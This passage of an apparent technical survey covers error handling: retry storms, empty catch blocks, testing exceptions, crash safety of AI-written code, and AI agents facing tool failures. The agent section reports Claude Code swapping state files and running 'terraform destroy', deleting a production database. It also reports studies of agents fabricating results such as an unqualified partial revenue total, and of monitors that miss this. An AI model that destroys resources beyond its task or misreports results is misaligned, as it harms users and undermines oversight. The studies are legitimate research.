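| 100% | 4.0 | 64.0 |

At a 50% failure rate, the extra layers of retries add little traffic, because the lowest service nearly always succeeds within four attempts and the services above it seldom have to retry. Mehan and Saluja suggest that a service failing half its requests beneath two retrying callers might receive about nine times its normal traffic, but if failures were independent, it would receive only twice the normal amount.

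Retries can overload a database even if it has twice the capacity it normally needs. Suppose the database can answer 1,000 calls a second and normally receives 500. When half the calls fail, retries raise the load to 1,000, its limit. If the failure rate rises further, the database starts to reject calls, and these rejections count as failures and cause more retries. At a failure rate of 90%, the services send ten times the normal load. By then the original fault may be gone and the retries alone may be keeping the database overloaded, even though every handler in the stack is doing what its programmer intended.

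Mehan and Saluja also simulated a chain of five services, each running at half its capacity. When three of the five degraded together, 55.4% of requests succeeded without any retries. With three retries per service, separated by growing, randomized delays, 41.5% succeeded. Retrying did worse than not retrying in all three scenarios, including one in which a single service failed half its requests.

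The load in the simulation rose far less than the formula predicts, by a factor of 1.34 in the worst scenario instead of 10.3. The services had queues of limited length and dropped requests when these were full, so much of the extra traffic never got through. The extra traffic still did harm by taking queue places from new requests. All three scenarios involved heavy, sustained failures, so they are weak evidence about the brief glitches that retries are meant to handle. A circuit breaker, which stops calling a service for a while once half the calls to it fail, kept the load close to normal and the success rate only slightly below what it was without retries.

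### How programmers configure retries

The usual advice is to limit the number of attempts, wait longer after each failure (backoff) and add jitter, a random variation in the delay. Jitter matters when many clients fail together. If 1,000 clients lose their connection at the same moment and each waits exactly one second, all 1,000 return at once. If each waits a random time between zero and two seconds, the service receives about 500 a second. The restarting programs at Google lacked this random variation.

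To find out whether programmers follow the advice, Mehan and Saluja searched the code of 200 popular open-source projects for retry settings. After removing examples, tests and duplicates, they had 113 settings from 23 projects. One of the 113 used jitter. In 35 cases (31%), the program retried immediately. Of the 73 settings that stated a number of retries, 32 allowed more than five. No project coordinated its retries with those of other services.

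The sample is narrower than the researchers intended. They had collected 1,000 candidate projects in three programming languages, but their program sorted the list by language, and the first 200 were all in Python. One project supplied 23 of the 113 settings. When the researchers searched the full code of 30 of the projects with no detected retries, they found retries in 10, mostly in loops that the programmers had written themselves. The true share of projects that retry is therefore probably near 41%, not the 11.5% that the original search found.

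Some operators also control retries outside the application, using network software such as Envoy that can cap retries as a share of traffic. A project without jitter in its code might run safely behind such a cap. The 1 in 113 figure is therefore good evidence of what programmers write in popular Python projects, but much weaker evidence of how large cloud services behave during an outage.

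## Why does error-handling code stay faulty, and which tests expose it?

Yuan and colleagues wrote a checking program called Aspirator to find out how common the simplest handler mistakes were. They ran it on nine distributed systems and reported many of the results to the developers. The developers' replies, comments in the code and the researchers' own experience suggested several reasons why handlers stay faulty.

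### Reasons for neglect

Some developers don't think these errors matter. One wrote, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception". Yuan and colleagues suspected that many developers change their minds only after a serious failure.

Others believe that the error can't happen. HBase contained this code:

```
try {
    t = new TimeRange(timestamp, timestamp + 1);
} catch (IOException e) {
    // Will never happen
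}
```

Creating a `TimeRange`, which is an interval, raises an exception if the end comes before the start. Here the end is the start plus one, so this happens only when the addition overflows. Java stores the timestamp as a 64-bit integer, and adding 1 to the largest such number, 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, produces the most negative one. The empty handler then hides the exception. Yuan and colleagues thought this could have caused data loss, and the developers later fixed it. Ariane 5's engineers also wrongly assumed that an error could not occur, in their case with an unprotected variable. Even when such an assumption is correct, it can become wrong if someone later changes the code that raises the exception.

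Correct error handling is also hard to work out. The programmer has to know what state the program is in after an operation fails partway, and the documentation of third-party components often doesn't explain their exceptions. One handler in CloudStack, which manages cloud computers, contained only the comment "Why this can happen? Ask God not me."

Finally, developers put features first when a deadline is near. Yuan and colleagues admitted that they had done this too. When they ran Aspirator on its own code, it found five empty handlers that they had written only to make the program compile. Java's compiler rejects code that neither catches a "checked" exception nor declares that it passes the exception on, and an empty catch block is the quickest way to satisfy this rule.

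Yuan and colleagues did not count how many developers held each view, so their work does not show which reason matters most. Some evidence suggests that the neglect is widespread. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (Lima, Rocha and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2015 survey of developers by Ebert and colleagues, which indicated that about 70% of software companies did not test exception handling and had no specific technique for doing so.

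Error-handling code probably also stays faulty because its mistakes can stay hidden for years, until the error it handles occurs, whereas mistakes in ordinary code tend to show up when someone first uses the feature. Tests could find these mistakes sooner, but tests for errors are harder to write. For example, testing how a program handles an unavailable database requires making the database unavailable, and such tests often pass on one run and fail on the next.

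### How often do tests exercise exceptions?

In the largest count, *How Java Programmers Test Exceptional Behavior*, Marcilio and Furia analyzed 1,123,846 tests from 1,157 popular Java projects. They found that 13% were exceptional tests, such as a test that passes a bad argument and expects an exception, and that 66% of the projects had at least one. An earlier study by Dalton and colleagues found such tests in 61% of 417 projects.

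The 66% figure overstates how common exceptional tests are in Java projects in general. Marcilio and Furia started with 2,672 projects and dropped about 1,500 that had no detectable tests in the standard framework, or had only the two that a development tool creates automatically. Of the original projects, only about 29% had an exceptional test.

There is no rule for what share of tests should be exceptional. Kropp and colleagues cited a textbook figure, for some mature test suites, of four or five tests of invalid conditions for every test of a valid one. The Java projects had about one exceptional test for every seven others. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the Java figure doesn't count a test of an invalid input as exceptional if the test expects an error code or a default value.

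Most exceptional tests also check only that a function signals an error, not how the calling program handles it. For example, a test might pass the month 13 to a calendar function and expect an exception. The 2014 failures arose in the calling program's response to errors, which such a test doesn't check. The 13% therefore mainly measures how often programmers test error signals, and they may test handlers less often.

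In *Exceptional Behaviors*, Hora and Fraser (2026) recorded every exception raised while the test suites of 25 Python systems ran, including those that the program's handlers caught before they reached the test. Of the 5,372 methods the tests executed, 21.4% raised an exception at least once. Among those, the median method raised one in 10% of its calls. One calendar method that rejects invalid months raised its exception in three of 221 calls.

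These figures are hard to interpret as a measure of neglect. Some of the other 78.6% of methods may be unable to raise an exception, and in Python an exception is often a normal result. For example, a method in Flask, a tool for building websites, checks whether one file path lies inside another by trying an operation and catching the exception raised if it doesn't. The method raised an exception in 441 of 448 calls, though nothing had gone wrong. Hora and Fraser warned researchers not to assume that a test that triggers an exception is testing abnormal behavior.

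Lima and colleagues measured test coverage in 27 Java libraries, most more than 11 years old and well maintained. In the median library, the tests executed 82% of all instructions. Based on the published figures for each library, median coverage was only 45% for instructions inside catch blocks and 43% for statements that raise exceptions. In BCEL, a library for analyzing compiled Java programs, the tests reached 2% of the catch blocks.

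The researchers also used mutation testing, planting 12,331 faults in exception code, one at a time. The test suites detected 68% of them, which Lima and colleagues found surprisingly good given the low coverage. The figure is probably too high. In BCEL, the tests reportedly detected 73% of the deletions of statements that raise exceptions, although they ran only 1% of those statements and a test can't detect the removal of a statement it never runs. Deleting such a statement can stop a program from compiling, because Java rejects a method that can end without returning a promised value, and the researchers may have counted many of these failures as detected faults.

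The results for finally blocks are easier to trust. A finally block runs whether or not an exception occurred, usually to close a file or release another resource, so ordinary tests execute it. In Compress, a library for compressed files, the tests covered 91% of the instructions in these blocks. But when the researchers deleted the blocks one by one, only 3 of the 39 deletions made a test fail. Tests can cover code without checking that it works correctly. For example, a test that reads a file and checks its contents will pass whether or not the program closes the file afterwards.

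### Static rules

A static checker examines a program without running it, so it can inspect a handler that no test has ever reached. Aspirator goes through a compiled Java program one instruction at a time. When it finds an instruction that can raise an exception, it looks up the catch block that would handle it and issues a warning in three cases:

- The block is empty or only writes to the log.
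- The block catches a broad category of exceptions and shuts the program down.
- The block contains a comment with "TODO" or "FIXME".

An empty catch block is not always a mistake, because the code after it may check whether the operation worked and handle the failure there. Aspirator therefore gives no warning if the try block sets a variable and the code right after the catch block checks it. For their tests, the researchers also configured Aspirator to ignore exceptions raised during shutdown or cleanup, as well as missing-file exceptions, most of which did not indicate a real error.

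The nine systems contained 36,745 handler blocks, and Aspirator took no more than 15 seconds per system on a laptop. Yuan and colleagues called a warning a bug if they were sure the handler could cause a failure once the exception occurred. If they couldn't work out the consequences, they called the warning a bad practice.

| Rule | Bugs | Bad practices |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the error or only logs it | 101 | 354 |
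| Catches too broadly and shuts down | 4 | 14 |
| Contains "TODO" or "FIXME" | 16 | 11 |
| Total | 121 | 379 |

Another 115 of the 615 warnings (19%) were false positives. Most arose because Aspirator doesn't analyze called functions, so it can miss a check inside one.

One of the bugs was in HBase. If the program failed to release its lock on a table, the handler logged a message and continued, so every server that needed the table could wait forever. The developers changed the handler to clean up and shut down the affected server. Shutting down was the right response here but the wrong one for the HDFS datanodes, so Aspirator warns about shutdowns only when the catch block is too broad.

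The researchers reported 171 of the bugs and bad practices. Developers fixed 73, confirmed another 70 but had not yet fixed them, rejected 17, and did not respond to the other 11. Confirmation of 143 out of 171 (84%) is a strong result, especially since most of the systems already used FindBugs, a checker with more than 400 rules. But it shows only that the developers agreed the code was wrong, not how many of these handlers would ever have caused an outage.

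Yuan and colleagues also calculated that Aspirator could have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems they studied. This is weaker evidence, because they derived the three rules from those same failures.

The number of warnings varied widely between projects. CloudStack accounted for 185 of the 379 bad practices, while Cassandra had two bugs and two bad practices in 4,365 handler blocks. Cassandra's programmers usually passed exceptions up to the calling code and handled them in one place at the top. Cassandra also had the smallest share of catastrophic failures in the 2014 sample. This fits the idea that careful handling prevents outages, but one project isn't enough to establish it.

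Static rules work for mistakes that look the same in every program. A rule could also flag a retry loop that has no delay or no limit on attempts, though Mehan and Saluja's similar search for retry settings missed many hand-written loops. Rules can't check a handler whose correctness depends on the system's purpose. For example, a reviewer has to know that HBase's master was trying to delete a record to see that it should not abort when the record is already gone.

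### Injecting faults and working backwards

A tester can instead cause errors deliberately. In the usual form of fault injection, which Yuan and colleagues call top-down, the tester starts the system, gives it typical work and causes faults while it runs, such as crashed nodes or failed disk writes. This tests the real handlers in a real system and can reveal interactions that nobody predicted.

The weakness of error injection is that the fault has to arrive at the right moment, as with the HBase master's second deletion. Hadoop's developers had their own error-injection framework, and Yuan and colleagues suggested that the failures in their sample were the ones such tools had missed. Many of those failures needed a rare sequence of events before the injected error could do any damage.

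Language models can now generate the faults to inject. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares faults written by a model with faults generated by fixed rules in OpenStack, a cloud platform. Rule-based tools need a separate rule for each kind of fault, while a model can adapt the fault to the surrounding code. The two approaches complemented each other, but both still need a realistic workload and an oracle that can judge how the whole system responded.

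Yuan and colleagues recommended testing from the bottom up, by picking an error handler and working out what would make it run. For the HBase master, a test could replace ZooKeeper with a stand-in that raises an exception whenever the master tries to delete a record.

Software can do some of this work. One technique, symbolic execution, treats a program's inputs as unknowns, collects the conditions that lead to a chosen line and solves for an input that satisfies them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *exLong*, gave similar information to a language model. Their tool starts from a statement that raises an exception and writes a test that reaches it. One example came from a program that interprets email searches, simplified here:

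```
if (isSpecial(next)) {
    if (next == '(') { ... }
    else if (next == ')') { ... }
    else throw new IllegalStateException();
}
```

Execution reaches the last line only if the next character is special but not a parenthesis. The tool gives the model this condition, the chain of function calls that leads to the line, and some of the project's ordinary tests to imitate. The model wrote a test that searches for an asterisk and expects the exception.

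Zhang and colleagues trained an existing model with seven billion parameters to generate tests for exceptional behavior. The resulting tool, exLong, did better than Randoop and EvoSuite, two established test generators, although each tool reached some statements that the others missed. *A Tool for Generating Exceptional Behavior Tests With Large Language Models* (2025) points out that Randoop and EvoSuite can't guarantee that a test will reach a particular exception, because they generate tests partly at random. Open-source developers accepted 23 of exLong's tests into their projects.

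exLong's tests check that a program signals an error, like most of the tests that Marcilio and Furia counted. Testing a handler also requires someone to decide what the right response would be. An exception that a stand-in raises may also be one that the real component never raises, in which case the developer can dismiss the result, just as a developer might dismiss a Ballista failure because no caller ever passes the bad value.

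#### A wrong handler and a missing one

Statement coverage can guide the search for untested handlers. Suppose a shop saves an order like this:

```
try {
    save(order);
} catch (DiskFullException e) {
    order.delete();
}
```

An error handler that deletes an order when the disk is full is wrong, because it should keep the order and try to save it elsewhere. If every test so far has had enough disk space, the coverage report marks the `delete` line as never executed. A tester who wants full coverage has to simulate a full disk, and that test will fail if it checks that the order still exists.

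Suppose that `save` can also raise a `NetworkException`, which nobody anticipated. No line in the program handles this error, so the coverage report has no line to mark as untested. One test with a working disk and one with a full disk give 100% coverage, but the first network failure in real use ends the program or the current task. The Java compiler reports an error if `NetworkException` is a checked exception, but not if it is unchecked, and Python has no such check.

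For the same reason, even full coverage of the handlers would not reliably have exposed the 16 complex bugs in the 2014 sample, which involved situations the developers had not considered.

#### What each method can find

Passing invalid inputs to an interface, as Ballista does, can reveal missing error-handling code because the tester's list of values doesn't depend on what the programmer wrote. A blank field in a policy would have crashed Google's Service Control in a test just as it did in June 2025. But this method leaves many handlers untested because many errors don't come from a caller. For example, no argument to `save` can fill up a disk.

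| Method | Starts from | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static rules | Patterns in the code | Empty, unfinished or overly broad handlers, including ones that never run | Handlers that look reasonable but do the wrong thing |
| Fault injection in a running system | Typical work plus a fault | Bad interactions between components, missing handlers for the injected faults | Failures that need a rare sequence of events |
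| Working back from a handler | An existing handler | Handlers that fail whenever they run | Missing handlers, errors the author didn't consider |
| Invalid inputs at an interface | A list of bad values | Missing checks on inputs | Mistakes in handling internal errors, such as a full disk |

The methods also differ in how much effort they take. A static checker runs in seconds and needs no oracle, so there is little reason to skip it. Fault injection needs a working system, and someone has to choose the faults. The HDFS client with faulty memory could have escaped all four methods. Fault injection would have found the problem only if the tester had thought to corrupt memory on the client, which is the machine that checks for corruption.

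### Does code written by AI repeat the neglect?

Language models learn to program largely from code that people have written. Zhang and colleagues argued that general code models are poor at writing exception tests because such tests are rare in that code. If so, models may also learn programmers' error-handling habits.

Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, had five models solve 4,442 Java tasks and checked the code with a static analyzer with about 550 rules. Exception-handling mistakes made up 11.6% to 16.75% of the bugs in each model's code. Some handlers caught very broad exceptions without reacting properly, as in the 2014 failures. The models also often raised a generic exception instead of a specific one, which makes it harder for the calling code to tell errors apart.

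These percentages sound worse than the underlying counts. Claude Sonnet 4 had about 70 exception-handling bugs in 370,816 lines of code, or one in every 5,300 lines. For OpenCoder-8B, the smallest model, it was about one in every 3,300. Sabra and colleagues work for Sonar, which makes the analyzer. They did not analyze human solutions to the same tasks, so their results can't show whether the models did better or worse than programmers. The models are also well behind those of late 2026, but the finding that models whose code passed more tests did not necessarily write code with fewer issues may still hold. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the most tests and had the most issues per passing task.

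#### Crashing the code

A more recent study ran the code and interrupted it. Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026), in *Safe by Accident*, collected 9,100 solutions from ten models to 24 everyday programming tasks, such as refunding an order. They crashed each program just before each of its writes to a database or file and each email it sent, then ran it again, as an operator would after a failure. A refund might work like this:

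```
add 50 to the customer's credit
mark the order as refunded
commit
```

If the program crashes between the first two lines, the result depends on a setting of the database library. In Python's default mode, the library automatically groups the writes into a transaction, which the database saves either completely or not at all. The crash cancels the refund, and the second run pays the customer once. In autocommit mode, the database saves each write immediately, so after the crash the customer has the credit but the order still counts as unrefunded, and the second run pays again. Autocommit is common, and Django, a popular tool for building websites, uses it by default.

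Of the database programs that survived every crash in the default mode, 54% left half-finished data in autocommit mode. The share ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. An ordinary test would not reveal the difference, because the refund works and every line runs. About 12% of the working database programs would also mislead a reviewer, because they used a Python construct that looks like a transaction but doesn't start one in autocommit mode.

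The cause was the order and grouping of the writes, not the content of error handlers. Mahmud and colleagues simulated some crashes as exceptions the program could catch and others as a sudden end to the process, but the difference changed the result for only five solutions. The study therefore tests whether the code allows for failure at all, which is closer to a missing handler than a wrong one. It also has no human comparison, and programmers may depend on the same default.

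Every model did better when the prompt included a sentence asking for data to stay consistent after a crash and for the program to be safe to run again. Strong models could also repair nearly all the unsafe code when told that it had failed. Telling the models only that the database was in autocommit mode cut the share of unsafe database code by 30 percentage points for the four models that the researchers accessed through commercial services, but made no difference for the six smaller code models that they ran themselves.

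#### Predicting exceptions

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, found a similar effect of prompting in a different task. They showed models a short Python function and an input, and asked what the function would return. In 834 cases, the correct answer was that it would raise an exception, as when a function looks up position 4 in a list of three items.

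With the standard prompt, which didn't mention exceptions, GPT-5.2 identified the right exception in 14.77% of these cases. When the researchers added an example and an instruction to give the type of any exception the code raised, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 80.58%. Gemini 3 Pro went from 48.56% to 98.20%, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano from 71.95% to 88.49%.

The standard prompt asked for only the output as a literal value, so a model that followed the instructions strictly had to invent a value when a program failed. GPT-5.2's low figure therefore doesn't mean that it couldn't recognize a failing program. Programmers who ask for a function rarely mention exceptions either, and if models treat those requests the same way, they will tend to write for the case in which everything works. The study can't confirm this because the models only predicted what programs would do and didn't write any.

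A prompt that mentioned both exceptions and data types also lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on programs that ran normally, from about 81% to 76%. In roughly 4% of the cases it had previously got right, it now predicted an exception that did not occur. The other two models' accuracy on these programs did not fall.

#### Adding exception code with models

In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 304 Java methods from 75 projects and removed the code that detected errors and raised exceptions. They gave a model each stripped method and the tests that expected the exceptions, and asked it to restore the behavior. In one case, a fax service had to reject a second initialization because it could have erased the service's settings. Their tool, ExCoder, also gave the model a list of available variables and the lines each test had executed.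 With this information, GPT-5 Mini passed the developers' tests on the first attempt 95.03% of the time, compared with 82.73% when given only the method and the tests. The projects were public, so some of the original code may have been in the models' training data.

*CATCHALL* (Tao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder task of writing handlers, which requires predicting which exceptions a piece of code in a large project might raise and then writing a suitable catch block. The tool gives the model information about where exceptions come from in the project and how other projects have handled similar ones. The resulting code passed its tests on the first attempt in 29% of cases, compared with 25% for the best earlier method. The model chose the intended kind of response 60.1% of the time, up from 48.0%.

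Part of the gap between 95% and 29% comes from the models, since Tao and colleagues used the older GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The tasks also differ, because ExCoder's tests specify exactly when to raise which exception, while someone writing a handler has to decide what the program should do next. Learning from other projects is also risky, because many of their handlers may be empty or too broad.

Neither ExCoder nor exLong can discover an error that nobody has considered. exLong writes tests for statements that already raise exceptions, while ExCoder uses existing tests to write those statements. If the programmer never imagined that someone might initialize the fax service twice, the project contains neither the statement nor the test, and a person or a model has to identify the possible error before either tool can help.

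## What do AI agents do when a tool fails?

On the evening of 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. Within about an hour, the agent had deleted the database of a different project, a course platform that held two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev described this on his blog, alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

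Grigorev managed both projects with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists them in a state file. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without the file, Terraform reported no error and planned to build everything from scratch, and Claude Code began to carry out the plan. Grigorev noticed that the list of new resources was far too long and stopped the agent, but it had already created some duplicates.

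Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. When it had trouble deleting resources one at a time, it switched to `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. The database, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table alone, disappeared along with its automatic backups. Amazon's staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

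Fortune (2026) traced the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. But the missing file had only caused duplicates, and `terraform destroy` would probably have removed just those if the agent had not swapped the state files. Grigorev blamed himself for letting the agent run commands without review. He had also rejected Claude's advice to keep the two projects separate, because combining them would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

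### Breaking the tools on purpose

The incident shows that an agent can act on incomplete information without getting an error message, but not how often this happens. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measured the frequency by injecting faults into agents' tools and comparing the agents' final answers with the correct ones.

The agents worked with real files, small databases, a web server on the same machine and a shell limited to 24 commands. The researchers wrote 30 tasks, each with a known answer and an alternative way to reach it. The minimum number of tool calls per task ranged from two to seven. The researchers chose one tool call per task in advance, and the fault occurred the first time the agent made that call.

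Timeouts, network errors and database locks had a 50% chance of clearing on each retry, so an agent that retried twice had a 75% chance of getting through. The other six faults recurred on every call, so the agent had to switch tools or find the data elsewhere to finish the task. Otherwise, it could only report the problem.

Kaynar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 525 faulted runs each. They sorted the final answers into correct answers, fabrications and honest failures. Correct answers could be reached through any valid workaround. Fabrications asserted wrong or unsupported values as fact. In honest failures, the agent reported that it could not get the data, or gave no result, and asserted nothing false.

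Overall, 45.6% of the runs ended correctly, 17.3% in fabrication and 37.1% in honest failure. Fabrication ranged from 5.5% of runs for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the smaller Llama model. The results also varied by fault:

| Fault | Effect of a retry | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | Same problem | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same problem | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
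| Permission denied | Same problem | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Same problem | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program exits with an error code | Same problem | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Same problem | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

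Truncated data led to fabrication more than twice as often as any other fault. (With web responses, this fault apparently rescaled numbers instead of cutting anything off.) Denied permission led to fabrication at an ordinary rate, 15.3%, even though it gave agents many more chances to make something up. Agents almost never recovered from a denial, probably because the operating system blocked the file whichever tool they used. Of the runs that did not end correctly, 63% ended in fabrication when the data was truncated and only 16% when permission was denied.

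Whether a fault could clear affected recovery less than one might expect. Agents recovered in 55% to 60% of runs with the three faults that could clear, and about as often with three of the faults that never cleared. The alternative routes may have made retries less important.

The type of fault explains about 6% of the variance in fabrication, and the choice of model about 4%. Kaynar and colleagues emphasize that the first share is 1.6 times the second, but both are small. Even when data was truncated, fabrication happened in fewer than four runs out of ten, so the better prediction for any such run is still no fabrication. Differences between tasks and chance presumably explain much of the rest of the variance.

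In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. The truncated-data fault fired in 307 runs, but in 84 of those it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. Kaynar and colleagues included all these runs in their rates, so the fabrication rate among agents that received damaged data is probably higher than 38.3%. On the other hand, some wrong answers may have had nothing to do with the fault. The published results cover only faulted runs, so they don't show how many wrong answers the same agents gave when every tool worked.

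### The right sum of the wrong rows

In one task, an agent had to add up a company's revenue. The tool returned only half of the rows, which added up to $32,000 instead of the correct total of $48,750. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00".

The agent added the numbers correctly but had no evidence for saying "all rows". A manager reading the answer would have no reason to doubt it, although $16,750 was missing. If the tool had denied access instead, the agent would have had no numbers to add.

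The faults in the table above don't all affect the same tools and tasks, so comparing them could be misleading. To test whether the returned content made the difference, Kaynar and colleagues ran a separate experiment on 27 tasks. They varied only that content and kept the tool, the moment of the fault and its persistence the same.

| Returned content | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
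| A misleading partial result | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| An explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

This is the best evidence in the paper that partial data causes fabrication. Honest failures were about equally common in all three conditions, so the denial mostly replaced fabrications with correct answers, a result Kaynar and colleagues don't discuss. An agent told that the data was unavailable could look for it elsewhere. The high rate of honest failure after a permission error in the main experiment was therefore probably due more to the lack of another route to the data than to the denial itself.

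The size of the effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a denial, but the smaller Llama model's rate fell only from 37% to 33%.

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion". The agent accepts the damaged data on first contact, without retrying the tool or questioning the data, and bases its answer on them. They contrast this with another possible explanation, in which an agent retries a broken tool many times, accumulates confusing output and invents an answer as it runs out of steps.

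Their retry counts are evidence against that second explanation. Among runs with recurring faults, 20.7% of those with at most one retry ended in fabrication, compared with 7.0% of those with three or more. But the counts include only retries of calls that visibly failed, and a truncated result looks like a success, so nearly all 324 truncated-data runs must be in the low-retry group. Without those runs and their roughly 124 fabrications, the group's rate would be about 15%, not far from the 11.9% for runs with exactly two retries. Most of the apparent benefit of retrying may therefore be due to differences in the kind of fault.

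Agents repeated the affected call at most once in 554 of the 609 runs with truncated or malformed data, which fits the idea that they noticed nothing wrong. The other 55 runs were too few to show whether repeating the call helped.

### Instructions, reasoning and checks

Kaynar and colleagues then tried to change the fabrication rate. They added a short instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value. In another set of runs, they had the model choose each action without first writing out its reasoning. They also built a Monitor, which supervised the agent and checked its final answer.

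| Condition | Correct | Fabrication | Fabrication with truncated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Honesty instruction | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Written reasoning removed | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |
| Monitor, answer checks in code only | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Full Monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

The honesty instruction worked best when the agent had received an explicit error. After a permission denial, for example, it cut fabrication from 15% to 6%. It didn't help with truncated data. An agent that adds up the rows it received, believing they are complete, is already following the instruction, since every number came from a tool.

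Written reasoning gave the agent a chance to notice that a result looked incomplete. Removing it increased fabrication by 8 percentage points overall and by 14 points when data was truncated. Even with written reasoning, agents fabricated in 38% of the runs with truncated data.

The Monitor's answer checks used ordinary code wherever possible. An early version had simply asked a language model whether an answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. The later version worked as follows:

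1. If the answer was a total, an average or a count, the code recalculated it from the rows the agent had retrieved.
2. For other values, it looked for the answer's main figures in the tools' output, and rejected the answer if none of them appeared there.
3. If the answer contained nothing to check, it asked the agent to restate the result.
4. In the remaining cases, a language model checked whether the agent had answered a different question from the one in the task.

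After a rejection, the agent could revise its answer once, which limited the harm from false alarms. The recalculation step was sometimes based on a misreading of the task and rejected correct answers, such as a total the agent had properly converted.

In the revenue example, the agent reported $32,000, which is the correct sum of the rows it retrieved. The recalculation would have caught an arithmetic mistake, such as a reported total of $50,000, but it couldn't show that the total was wrong because the code had only the same half of the data. Catching this kind of error requires information from outside the damaged result, such as an independent count of the rows.

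The full Monitor also used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to review the agent's steps and give advice, which may account for part of the improvement. But this review began only after an error appeared, and truncated data produces no error. In 224 of the 324 truncated-data runs, the Monitor never intervened.

### Errors that look like success

Two other studies from 2026 distinguish between errors that a tool reports and errors that it doesn't. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash questions about fictional company records, such as the balance of a bank account. The model had to call a tool, but the tool never returned a usable value and no retry or other source could supply one, so the only right response was to report the failure.

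In the study, a response counted as dishonest if it was a fabrication or gave a false excuse, such as claiming that the model was not allowed to view account balances. Under a typical deployment prompt, which told the model to base its answer on the tool's output, 14.1% of 688 responses were dishonest, and almost all of these were fabrications.

None of the responses were dishonest when the tool reported a timeout or a server error. Some were dishonest when the tool returned the status "ok" without a usable value. This happened in 45.3% of responses when the value had been replaced with "[REDACTED]", 23.3% when it was garbled and 18.6% when it was out of date. A model might give the user the garbled text as the balance, or treat missing data as zero.

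Sethi and colleagues found that truncated responses were the least harmful of these unreported failures, with a rate of only 3.5%. They cut off the response before the requested value, which left an obvious gap. Truncated data was by far the worst fault in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, where enough rows remained to calculate a plausible total. Both results suggest that agents are most likely to fabricate when the remaining data could pass for an answer and nothing marks it as faulty.

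The studies differ more on errors that the tool does report. Agents in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment still fabricated in 6% to 15% of runs after timeouts, denials and similar errors, while agents in the simpler experiment never did. Kaynar and colleagues' tasks had several steps and data sources, so an agent could continue after an error and go wrong later. The simpler experiment used one tool and one missing value, which left fewer opportunities for that. The studies also used different models, so the simpler experiment's result does not mean that a clear error message always prevents fabrication.

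#### Giving the agent a way to report failure

Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. None specified what the model should do if a tool failed. The researchers then added a short instruction to their own prompt that required the model to write a line before answering, either `retrieval_status: OK` or, if the tool had returned no usable value, `retrieval_status: FAILED`.

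Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87% (from 97 to 6 of the 688 responses). Telling the model to verify the tool's output, without giving it a named status for failure, reduced the rate only to 6.5%. The line also reduced dishonesty with the prompts of three existing frameworks, though less completely. With CrewAI's prompt, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on the half of the topics that the researchers had held back for this test.

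This is an impressive result for a few lines of text, but every tool response in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. A company that adopted the instruction would also need to know how often it makes an agent reject good data. The instruction might not have helped with the revenue total, because it lists errors, empty results, redactions, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape, none of which describes half a table of valid rows.

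#### Stronger models and hidden faults

Neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor any of the four models that Kaynar and colleagues tested was among the strongest of late 2026. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) included more capable models in *When Tools Fail*. They built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and injected faults that were either explicit, such as a "not found" error, or implicit, such as a negative number of items in stock. Some faults of each kind cleared after the first call, and others recurred.

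The researchers ran each model with a standard prompt and with one that warned it of possible failures. The table shows the share of tasks that two of the models completed.

| Model and prompt | No fault | Explicit, clears | Explicit, recurs | Implicit, clears | Implicit, recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, alerted | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
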